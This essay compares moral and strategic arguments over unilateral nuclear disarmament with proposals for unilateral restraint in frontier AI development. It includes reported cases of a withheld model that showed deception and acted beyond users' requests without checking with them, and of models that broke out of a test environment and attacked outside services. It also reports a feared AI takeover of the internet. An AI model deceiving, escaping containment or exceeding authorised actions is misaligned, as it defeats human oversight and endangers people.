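# Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament and Unilateral AI Restraint: What the Cold War Arguments Show

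## What it means to disarm alone, and to hold back AI alone

Unilateral nuclear disarmament means giving up nuclear weapons without waiting for rivals to do the same. From the late 1950s to the 1980s it was a serious proposal in Western politics, above all in Britain, where a mass movement and, for a time, one of the two main parties supported it. Philosophers and churches argued over whether a state had a moral duty to adopt it. Unilateral AI restraint is a newer, similar proposal in which a company or country slows, limits or stops its development of advanced artificial intelligence while rivals continue. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began publicly calling for a slowdown. Critics objected that rivals would not stop, much as critics of unilateral disarmament had.

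### How deterrence works

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The credibility of a nuclear threat depends on how likely the weapons are to survive an attack and be used in response. If a state keeps all its bombers at a dozen known airfields, a rival could destroy its means of retaliation by hitting those airfields without warning, and so would have little to fear from starting a war. Strategists call such an opening attack a first strike. The possibility of a first strike makes a crisis more dangerous, because the state with the exposed bombers has a reason to launch them before they are destroyed, and the rival, expecting this, has a reason to attack even sooner.

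Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, set out this problem in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959). The remedy was a second-strike force, meaning weapons that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike and that can still reach its territory afterwards. Missile submarines were the best suited to this because they are very hard to find at sea. The United States sent its first on patrol in 1960, and Britain followed in 1968. When two rivals both have such a force, each can destroy the other even after the worst attack the other can make. This is called mutual assured destruction. In the later 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, judged that deterrence required the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. According to the theory, two governments in that position would never start a nuclear war on purpose,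 though mutual assured destruction offered less protection against war by accident or misjudgement.

Within this scheme, giving up one's weapons first looked reckless. A disarmed state could not answer a nuclear attack, and a rival might extract concessions merely by threatening one. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, could not retaliate in kind. Western governments also counted on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, so disarming would also have exposed them to conventional war. Lackey (1986), in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, recorded the usual objection that the chance of nuclear war is quite small with deterrence, while a Soviet nuclear attack on the West is nearly certain without it. Lackey, an American philosopher and critic of deterrence, thought such estimates false and wanted his fellow critics to argue so at length. Others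 replied that a country without nuclear weapons gives an enemy less reason to strike it.

The same logic implied that partial disarmament might be more dangerous than keeping a full arsenal or having none. A large, well-hidden arsenal deters attack, and a state with no arsenal threatens nobody. But a state with only a few weapons in known places gives a rival both a motive for a first strike and a good chance of success.

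### Disarming alone, in pairs and together

A state disarms unilaterally when it gives up weapons without requiring other states to do the same. Unilateralists may hope that others will follow, and may even think it likely. In bilateral disarmament, two states cut their forces under an agreement, and each makes its cuts because the other does. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, destroying all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and admitting each other's inspectors. Multilateral disarmament applies the same condition among many states, and the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 undertook to pursue negotiations towards it. Most opponents of unilateralism in Britain called themselves multilateralists. They said they shared the goal of disarmament, but argued that a state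 which gives up its weapons unilaterally has nothing left to bargain with.

Unilateral disarmament had a natural appeal in Britain, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, but had a much smaller arsenal than the superpowers and was allied with the United States. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held its first public meeting in February 1958, with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as its president, and that Easter thousands of people marched from London towards the weapons research establishment at Aldermaston. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), Russell called for negotiated disarmament between the superpowers, and wanted Britain to renounce its bomb to discourage more states from acquiring one. The Labour Party's conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960 but reversed the decision a year later. CND then shrank through the 1960s.

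The British disarmament movement grew again after December 1979, when NATO decided to station new American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Labour, led by Michael Foot, a founder member of CND, went into the 1983 general election promising a non-nuclear defence policy within the next parliament. A Labour government would refuse the cruise missiles and cancel Trident, the planned new submarine system, whatever Moscow did, but it would include the existing Polaris submarines in disarmament negotiations. Senior figures in the party disagreed in public over what would happen to Polaris if the talks failed. Labour took 27.6 per cent of the vote, its lowest share since 1918. A split in the party and the Falklands war had also hurt it, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought about nuclear weapons alone. By the end of the decade the party had dropped the policy.

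Philosophers returned to the subject in the same years. Lackey attributed their interest more to fear of war than to any change in the weapons, since Ronald Reagan's early nuclear policy differed little from Jimmy Carter's. Soviet troops had crossed a border in 1979 for the first time since 1968, and senior American officials were talking of nuclear "shots across the bow" and of "prevailing" in a nuclear conflict. In June 1982 about 700,000 people demonstrated in New York's Central Park, many of them calling for a mutual freeze on new weapons. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* appeared that year, the American Catholic bishops' letter *The Challenge of Peace* in 1983, and Lackey's *Moral Principles and Nuclear Weapons* in 1984, along with several collections of papers by philosophers and strategists.

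Few of these writers wanted to give up all nuclear weapons at once. The bishops condemned fighting with nuclear weapons but accepted possessing them for deterrence, for the time being, as a necessary evil. The Oxford philosopher Anthony Kenny went further in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) and condemned possession too, because it requires people who are willing to commit mass murder. Yet his programme, as Lackey summarised it, was partial. The Western powers would take their shorter-range missiles out of Europe, make substantial cuts in the British and French forces, cancel every new nuclear system, and scrap the American land-based missiles and bombers, while strengthening their conventional forces. Some missile submarines would stay at sea under a policy of possession without use. These steps were unilateral because none depended on Soviet agreement. "Disarming alone" thus covered proposals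 ranging from cancelling one missile to abolishing a national arsenal, and an argument for a modest step does not necessarily support abolition.

### Degrees of AI restraint

Restraint in AI has a comparable range. A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, typically spends months on a new model. It trains the model on very large amounts of data, improves it by reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score), tests it, and puts it on sale. The company can hold back at any of these points, and it gives up more the earlier it does so.

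The mildest way to hold back AI alone is to finish a model and not release it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, linked the fault to the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, a strength that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, while other press accounts call it a cancellation.

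OpenAI stayed in the AI race when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. OpenAI gave up sales of one product and kept its research programme, its customers and whatever it had learned from building the model. Withholding a model also leaves some of the danger in place. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. Because this happened during OpenAI's own testing, a decision about what to sell would not have prevented it.

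A developer that worries about such incidents has to intervene earlier, by delaying a training run. OpenAI did so in August, according to its own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It also began to monitor its models more closely, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development for safety reasons, and noted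 that other research and work on customer products continued. Anthropic, its closest rival, had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Stopping capability research is a much larger step. The company would still sell its existing models, and might still study how to make them safe, but it would no longer try to build stronger ones. This is roughly what campaigners mean by a "pause", and none of the leading laboratories has adopted it. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes their reluctance to a collective fatalism. He says people in the industry believe that someone will eventually invent any technology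 that is possible, which makes an indefinite pause seem pointless.

The last degree of restraint is to leave the field, which for a company would mean closing its frontier work for good. Individuals can leave more easily. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

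States face this choice as well as companies, and the same act can be collective for a country's companies but unilateral for the country. A company that stops alone leaves the work to competitors at home and abroad. A government can stop every company on its territory, but foreign competitors can continue. Senator Bernie Sanders has been pressing for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal in the United States. Under such a law, an American laboratory would stop together with its American rivals, but the United States would be stopping alone if China carried on.

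### September 2026

The subject moved from specialists to heads of government within a few days. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. It had done little damage, but a more capable group of AI agents with the same disregard for its instructions could do far worse, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

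Amodei had thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or to act on their own, and researchers would have had little to study in the time they gained. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it to make models reliably follow human intentions. He used "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough over each advance to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He said it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

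Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the first is unilateral. Anthropic committed itself at once to admitting outside evaluators, with access like that of employees, who would check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step does not itself slow anything, but Amodei valued it because it would let others verify a slowdown, which would come in the later steps and require partners. In the terms of the nuclear debate, he was a multilateralist who had made one unilateral gesture. His Cold War comparison fits that reading, because it was to mutual agreements of the sort unilateralists had declined to wait for. ABC News'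 *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he likened an international speed limit on self-improving AI to the treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent.

The other laboratories agreed surprisingly quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI responded an hour after the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI after two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine. It was much less clear what they had agreed to. Hassabis endorsed the direction and said the details needed work. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and added that it did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. None of them said what rate of progress would count as slow.

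Objections about China came the same day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the public would know the appeal was an attempt to capture their regulators or an election-season manoeuvre. President Trump said on 13 September that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

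Amodei had already conceded much of this. He wrote that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious risk to national security. On this view, a country can use its lead to work on safety until the lead runs out. The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal, and people disagree about it. If Trump is right that the United States is well ahead, it has time to slow down, which counts against his conclusion. But Castillo and Chan noted that Chinese models are by some measures just as capable as American ones, in which case the United States has almost no room to slow down.

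Amodei wanted to protect the lead by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which may have made the third step of his plan harder. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI. In the version carried by China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026), he called for all parties to promote open and inclusive development together and did not mention slowing down. But the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's risks, so the government is not indifferent to them.

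The companies have a similar problem with one another. Martin, in his Council on Foreign Relations piece, described Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Each company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI had put off its sale. Neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, compared the moment to the atomic arms race and thought that slowing down works only for someone who believes the other side will slow down too. OpenAI was still arguing at the start of December that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors.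 It therefore proposed common thresholds that no developer would cross without proving its safeguards, in a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Strand and Sacks, like the multilateralists of the 1980s, hold that a rival's refusal weakens the case for stopping, because one's own restraint then adds less safety and gives an advantage to someone who may be less careful. But the refusal can also strengthen the case. If the danger comes from building the technology, a rival who carries on has already created some of it, and a second builder adds more and gives everyone less time to prepare. Russell and Kenny knew that the Soviet Union might keep its weapons whatever the West did, and they thought their countries should act anyway. Their opponents saw the same fact as the best reason not to.

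## Whether it is wrong to threaten mass killing one hopes never to carry out

Kenny's objection to the willingness to commit mass murder did not depend on what Moscow did. It is a version of the most familiar moral argument against nuclear deterrence, which does not fail merely because nobody has fired. Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), examined it closely. He opposed deterrence himself but thought this a poor reason for doing so. The argument runs as follows:

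1. It would be wrong to retaliate against cities with nuclear weapons.
2. Nuclear deterrence requires a conditional intention to do so, that is, an intention to retaliate if the enemy attacks.
3. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what one knows it would be wrong to do.
4. Therefore nuclear deterrence is wrong, even if it works and the weapons never leave their silos.

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka named premise 3 the Wrongful Intentions Principle, and most of the philosophical dispute has been about it.

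### Whether retaliation would be wrong

Two rules from the just-war tradition support premise 1. The rule of discrimination forbids intentionally killing noncombatants, and the rule of proportionality forbids force whose expected harm outweighs its expected good. A strike on a city breaks the rule of discrimination on any reasonable definition of a noncombatant. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, pointed to the millions of children under fifteen and people in hospitals and nursing homes, and to citizens of other countries whom fallout would reach. But Graham Leonard, then bishop of London, suggested in 1982 that using nuclear weapons could be morally acceptable "in a fallen world".

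Smaller strikes are harder to judge, since firing a missile at a remote base might satisfy both rules. Kenny therefore thought the crucial question was whether any use of nuclear weapons is both ethically justified and extensive enough to deter. McMahan doubted that any realistic use meets both conditions. A limited strike frightens an enemy mainly because it may lead to a larger one, and that same danger makes the strike disproportionate.

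### Kavka's three paradoxes

Kavka attacked the Wrongful Intentions Principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), which became the opening chapter of his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). He admitted that the principle looks obvious. If a man sets out to commit murder but his victim dies of a heart attack just beforehand, most people think he is as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to change this, since someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is still guilty if the insult never comes.

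Kavka then described a case in which the principle gives trouble. A nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening retaliation, and it must mean the threat, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. Yet it knows that if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race. He called this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes that:

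- it probably has to intend, conditionally, to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence;
- this intention would very likely deter the offence;
- the harms of the offence and of the sanction are both very large, and a rational utilitarian weighing of harms and probabilities substantially favours having the intention;
- if the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

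Kavka also needed one moral assumption to derive his three paradoxes. He assumed that when enormous harm is at stake, and people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent fails to act, the agent should do whatever is most useful, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He added the last condition for absolutists, who forbid certain acts outright but need not forbid every small risk of committing one.

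*It can be right to intend an act that one knows would be wrong to carry out.* An intention normally matters because of the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also has effects of its own, which Kavka called autonomous effects. It changes what the enemy does, and if deterrence succeeds, the intended act never takes place.

*A good and rational agent may be unable to do the right thing.* In a special deterrent situation, it would be right to form the intention to retaliate, but an agent who is both rational and morally good could not form it. She sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, and nobody can rationally intend what she sees conclusive reasons not to do. Forcing herself to make a pledge would not give her the intention. A vengeful person who wants to punish the attacker at any cost to others could form it easily.

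*It can be right to corrupt oneself.* A good agent who needs the intention to retaliate, but cannot form it while she remains good, may therefore have a duty to try to become worse. She might, for instance, undergo re-education that leaves her preferring revenge to the lives of innocent people. Kavka added that agents who already have this intention, as the nuclear powers may, could be wrong to give it up by reforming, because it prevents war. If so, a government's wish to clear its conscience would be a bad reason to disarm.

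Defenders of the principle offered counterexamples. James Sterba compared the deterring state to a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman hopes not to shoot and will probably not have to, but his intention is plainly wrong. Kavka replied that the gunman is not preventing anything unjust. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it back at once to pay for an operation to save his child's life, it would be much less clear that his threat was wrong. This reply weakens the principle as a rule without exceptions, but it also shows how much Kavka's case depends on his stipulations. If deterrence is not necessary, or not very likely to work, a state is not in a special deterrent situation, and the usual objection to intending murder applies.

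McMahan reached a similar result with a different argument. If the ban on intending to use nuclear weapons is not absolute, sufficiently good consequences can outweigh it, and a defender of deterrence will say that peace and freedom do. If the ban is absolute, running a deterrent that never fails is as wrong in itself as fighting a nuclear war. McMahan found that conclusion absurd, and noticed that people who used the argument did not seem to believe it either. The American Catholic bishops, for example, accepted deterrence for the time being even though they declared that it must not involve an intention to kill the innocent. Dworkin thought both the use and the threat impermissible, but denied that this made them equally wrong. In his example, it is worse to fire a pistol with six bullets at a baby than one with five, though both are impermissible. His answer makes the absolute ban less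 absurd, but it does not defend the bishops' position, since on his view a state must still give up the threat.

### Gauthier's reply and Lewis's objection

In the end, Kavka narrowed the Wrongful Intentions Principle to exclude special deterrent situations, though he still thought retaliation wrong. In 1984 the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier proposed the opposite solution, at least on the question of rationality. He kept the link between intention and act and concluded that retaliation can be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) explains that Gauthier built his case on situations in which an agent benefits from intending to do something but not from doing it. If a state does best by adopting a policy of retaliation, then adopting the policy is rational, and so is any act the policy requires. Gauthier did not deny that retaliating would do the state more harm than good.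 He thought that people who judge each act separately deprive themselves of threats that would have protected them.

David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, rejected this step. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), he argued that the intention and the act should be judged separately. Forming an intention today is one action and retaliating tomorrow is another, so one can consistently call the first right and the second wrong. Unfortunately, the first may cause the second if deterrence fails.

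Lewis admitted that this seems too quick, because the same person performs both actions. An officer in a missile silo who intends to retaliate has done his best to protect his country, and is now prepared to massacre people who had no say in their government's attack. Lewis called him "a strange mixture of good and evil" and thought that only someone who had to send the whole man to heaven or hell would need a single verdict on him.

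Kavka's toxin puzzle supports Lewis. A rich man offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very ill for a day. He can tell what you intend, and he pays in the morning. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you have the money and no reason to drink. If a rational intention made the act rational, you ought to drink the toxin anyway, which Kavka thought plainly false.

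Gauthier accepted that conclusion, and in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) wrote that it would be mad not to be the sort of person who drinks the toxin. But he now held that keeping a commitment is rational only if making and keeping it leaves you better off than you would have been without it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars is worth a day's illness. So does keeping a promise to help a neighbour with the harvest in return for help with your own. Retaliating after a threat has failed does not, because it leaves a state worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier conceded that if this account is correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken. Under the new test, a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, which is close to what Kavka had said about good agents.

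Lewis thought the puzzle irrelevant to nuclear policy because it assumes the retaliator knows that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack, a real president would not know how much of the country was left, what weapons the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. A counterattack could be the best gamble available. Lewis hoped and believed that American officers intended to do only what would be right in the circumstances, and he thought this frightening enough to deter anyone. If they intended more than that, he thought they were wrong, because the extra threat was dangerous and unnecessary. Kavka and Kenny objected that an all-out salvo against cities still stood behind the lesser threats. Lewis acknowledged that American war plans included massive attack options, but replied that having a plan is different from intending to carry it out. The planners may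 indeed have had no such intention, but it is hard for anyone outside the government to check.

### Deterring without the intention

If Lewis is right, premise 2 is false, and a state can deter without intending anything wicked. It might try to do this in three main ways.

A state might bluff, with its leaders keeping the weapons and threatening to use them while secretly resolving never to do so. McMahan objected that a nuclear force needs a long chain of command. Even if the president is bluffing, the crews cannot all be, because an enemy would soon find out. The armed forces therefore have to select and train people who will fire when ordered. A politician in a democracy also cannot campaign on a promise to bluff, so citizens who vote for deterrence authorise a real intention, whatever their leader privately thinks. Dworkin answered that the crews intend only to obey orders. This is a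 weak defence, since they know what the orders would be.

A state might keep its weapons and plans but not decide whether to retaliate unless it is attacked. Kavka called this a No Intention policy. It draws on what strategists call existential deterrence, the view that having a force able to retaliate is enough to deter. McMahan tested the idea with two imaginary countries facing the same enemy. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate. The leaders of Incertia have not decided, because of moral scruples, though they might well fire under the pressure of an attack. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia than Sinceria. Overall, Incertia is more likely to end up using its weapons, yet by the argument from intention only Sinceria does wrong. McMahan took this as a sign that the wrong lies somewhere other than in the intention.

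Kavka doubted that a country lacks the intention to retaliate just because its leaders are undecided. He suggested that a nation intends to retaliate if it has the means, has plans to use them, and would probably carry those plans out. A country can meet all three conditions before its president has decided whether to retaliate. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, considered existential deterrence the only theory that goes some way towards saving the rationality of nuclear threats, but still found deterrence "an ethical abomination".

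Finally, a state might aim only at military targets. Kavka called this Scrupulous Retaliation and saw two difficulties. An enemy could move its most valuable forces into or near cities, and a milder threat might not deter a reckless leader, so more civilians could die than if the threat had been harsher. Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), argues that technology and law have since made this option much better. During the Cold War, a Polaris missile carried a large warhead and would have landed more than a mile from its target half the time. The United States now has far more accurate bombs, whose yield it can reduce to a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. Since 2013 its stated policy has been that nuclear war plans must follow the law of armed conflict and that it will not intentionally target civilians.

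Sagan would base deterrence on threats to an enemy's armed forces and leaders, using conventional weapons wherever those are enough. He would also have a state renounce retaliation against civilians, even if its own civilians were attacked. A critic told him privately that less collateral damage would mean weaker deterrence. Sagan replied that if a state relies on the damage to deter, the damage is no longer collateral. He concedes that threatening leaders can make them fear a sudden strike on themselves, and that threatening weapons can tempt an enemy to fire first. Lewis (1986) had already noted that supporters of targeting cities and supporters of strategies for fighting a nuclear war each accused the other of risking massacres at home and abroad, and that both were right. A state that follows Sagan's advice may no longer intend to kill civilians, but it still risks killing them in very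 large numbers.

### Innocent people as hostages

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey's objection to threatening civilians does not depend on whether anyone secretly intends to carry out the threat. In *The Just War* (1968) he imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody is killed or injured on the roads, because every driver has found a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this an obviously wicked way to regulate traffic, because it uses innocent lives to restrain the drivers. In the same way, a state that aims its weapons at cities restrains an enemy government by endangering that country's children.

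The comparison is imperfect because, as Michael Walzer noted in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the hostages of nuclear deterrence lead ordinary lives, while a baby on a bumper already suffers something. But Ramsey objected mainly to using people, and Dworkin made this objection more exact with two imaginary defences. An autoretaliator, a device he borrowed from Kavka, diverts half of all incoming missiles to targets its owner has chosen, and the owner chooses enemy cities. A bounce-back shield returns half of them to wherever they came from, which may also be near cities. The two might kill exactly the same people, but Dworkin thought only the shield was permissible. If the enemy moved its civilians out of danger, the autoretaliator's owner would have to aim at them again, because the plan works only while they are at risk. The shield's owner would not need to change anything if the enemy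 moved its missiles away from cities.

Kavka replied that this shows something about the owners' characters but does not make the autoretaliator wrong. He argued that a person may throw a stick of dynamite out of a window to save himself, even though it could hurt someone in the street. The example misses Dworkin's point. The man with the dynamite does not benefit from people being in the street and would be glad to find it empty, but a state that deters by threatening a city needs there to be people in it.

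### Imposing a risk of death

McMahan and Lackey both concluded that the argument from intention should be replaced by one about risk, though they had different risks in mind. McMahan proposed that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that may lead one's government to do it in one's name. This principle condemns both Sinceria and Incertia, and it explains why hoping never to fire is not enough of an excuse. McMahan did not treat the principle as absolute, so a large enough danger from disarming could override it.

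Lackey argued in 1982 that nuclear deterrence cannot be justified even by counting lives, because a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack. In *Immoral Risks* (1985), he added that deterrence is wrong because it imposes a risk of death on people who have not accepted it, and that this risk counts morally even if the deaths never come. Suppose a dictator tells a hundred people that he will either draw one name and execute that person, or draw a number that gives a one per cent chance of executing them all. Each person faces a one per cent chance of death either way.

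An obvious reply is that everybody imposes risks on others. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and few people think driving is wrong. Lackey answered with the legal scholar George Fletcher's principle that imposing a risk is fair when the other party can impose a similar one in return. Drivers are mostly pedestrians too, but the citizens of a country without nuclear weapons cannot impose a similar risk on the superpowers. By Lackey's count, the five states that practised deterrence had about 1.6 billion of the world's 4.9 billion people. The other two-thirds bore the risk without being able to return it, and the nuclear states were trying to preserve that imbalance.

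Nuclear deterrence also differs from driving in scale. Lackey supposed that one nuclear war might kill 200 million people outside the United States through its effects on the climate. If American drivers kill 20,000 other people a year, they would take 10,000 years to kill that many, and he did not believe that deterrence could last that long without a catastrophe. He also refused to give the United States credit for never having started a preventive war, because avoiding one was already its duty, just as staying sober is a driver's duty and not a contribution to public safety.

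Lackey's argument is stronger than the argument from intention because it does not require anyone to know what a president would do. But consent cannot be necessary for every risk. Kavka pointed out that a state may quarantine people with a contagious disease even if they do not gain from it, provided that others gain enough. Dworkin considered whether Soviet citizens might gain from American deterrence, since it may prevent conventional wars that would kill them, and found no evidence either way. An absolute rule is not a good way to avoid these comparisons. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, showed that such a rule becomes absurdly demanding if it forbids every risk of a wrong, and may become irrelevant if it applies only when the wrong is certain. There is still a strong presumption against endangering people who have not agreed to it, but its weight depends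 on how large the danger is and what would have to be given up to remove it.

### What carries over to AI

A company that trains an AI model threatens no one and has no conditional intention to kill. Its plan can succeed without anyone being in danger, and it would make more money if its models turned out to be perfectly safe. In Dworkin's terms, it is closer to the owner of the bounce-back shield than to a state that aims at cities. The argument from intention and Ramsey's complaint about hostages therefore mostly do not apply to it. They would apply if a government built AI systems to threaten civilians, for instance by disabling a rival's hospitals and water supply, but the wrong would then lie in the threat and would be the same with any other weapon.

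The risk argument also applies to AI, though more easily in Lackey's form than in McMahan's. Kavka distinguished deliberately risking someone's death from risking that one will later kill deliberately. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger does the first, and a mild young man who joins a violent gang does the second. A nuclear state resembles the young man, and McMahan's principle addresses that kind of risk. A developer that might lose control of its model resembles the driver, since no human being would have decided to cause the deaths. Lackey's objection applies to both the state and the developer, because the people who would die have not accepted the risk.

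This objection may be even harder for AI developers to answer. If Amodei is right that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, a few companies are endangering almost everyone, and hardly anyone outside the industry can endanger them in return. Lackey's example of the sober driver also applies to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Declining to sell a model it considered unsafe does not give the company a right to run other risks.

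Developers can reply, as nuclear states mostly could not, that the people at risk also stand to gain, from new medicines for example. Dworkin allowed that an expected benefit to the people at risk might justify endangering them, but only if those people could control and limit the power that others exercised on their behalf. Most of the world has no such control over American or Chinese AI companies. Outside evaluators like those Amodei promised to admit would help a little, because they could at least tell the public how large the risk is.

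The closest thing in AI to a deterrent threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes it as a regime resembling mutual assured destruction, in which rivals use preventive sabotage against any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. This sabotage could mean corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre.

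Despite the name, such a threat is aimed at computers rather than cities, so a state could carry it out without setting out to kill civilians, and premise 1 may not hold. Sabotage can also stop or delay the project itself, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after the attack it was supposed to prevent. A state may then have good reason to do what it threatened, so it is not in Kavka's special deterrent situation and has no need to corrupt itself. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a better precedent than nuclear deterrence.

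The threat is harder to justify in other ways. A nuclear attack is plainly unjust, but a country that trains a powerful model may be acting within its rights, and its rivals would be threatening force against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. It is also much harder to tell when a state has crossed the line. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors can measure the neutrons from a warhead but have no comparable way to detect in advance what an AI system will do. A state might therefore carry out its threat by mistake, or have to carry it out repeatedly. Sabotage between nuclear powers could lead to nuclear war, and Lackey's objection applies fully to that risk.

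A state that unilaterally stops developing AI keeps its hackers and aircraft, so it could still threaten, and try, to stop a rival from going further. Nuclear disarmament did not leave a comparable option, because a state that gives up its nuclear weapons also gives up the means of making a nuclear threat.

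## Expected-value arguments for and against disarming alone

Kavka defended the intention to retaliate only where weighing the harms and their probabilities clearly favours deterrence. Lackey argued in *Missiles and Morals* (1982) that the United States was not in such a situation. He compared nuclear policies by the number of people each would probably kill, leaving aside intentions, hostages and consent.

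The comparison uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of a policy's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If lives are the measure, a 10 per cent chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as a hundred certain deaths. Lackey argued as a utilitarian, so he gave deaths in the Soviet Union and neutral countries the same weight as American deaths.

### Three policies and four decision rules

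Lackey considered three policies for the United States: Superiority, Equivalence and Nuclear Disarmament. Under Superiority, the country keeps a second-strike force, tries to acquire a first-strike force, and threatens to use both. Under Equivalence, it keeps only the second-strike force and threatens only to retaliate. Under Nuclear Disarmament, it gives up its second-strike force even if the Soviet Union keeps its own, though it may still build up its conventional forces. Sterba records that Lackey also used the names "victory" and "détente" for armed strategies. Superiority was the easiest to reject, because a rival that fears a first strike has a reason to fire first. It was harder to choose between Nuclear Disarmament and Equivalence, which is deterrence as most of its defenders understood it.

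He applied four rules for choosing under uncertainty, some more trustworthy than others, and concluded that disarmament was the best choice under all of them.

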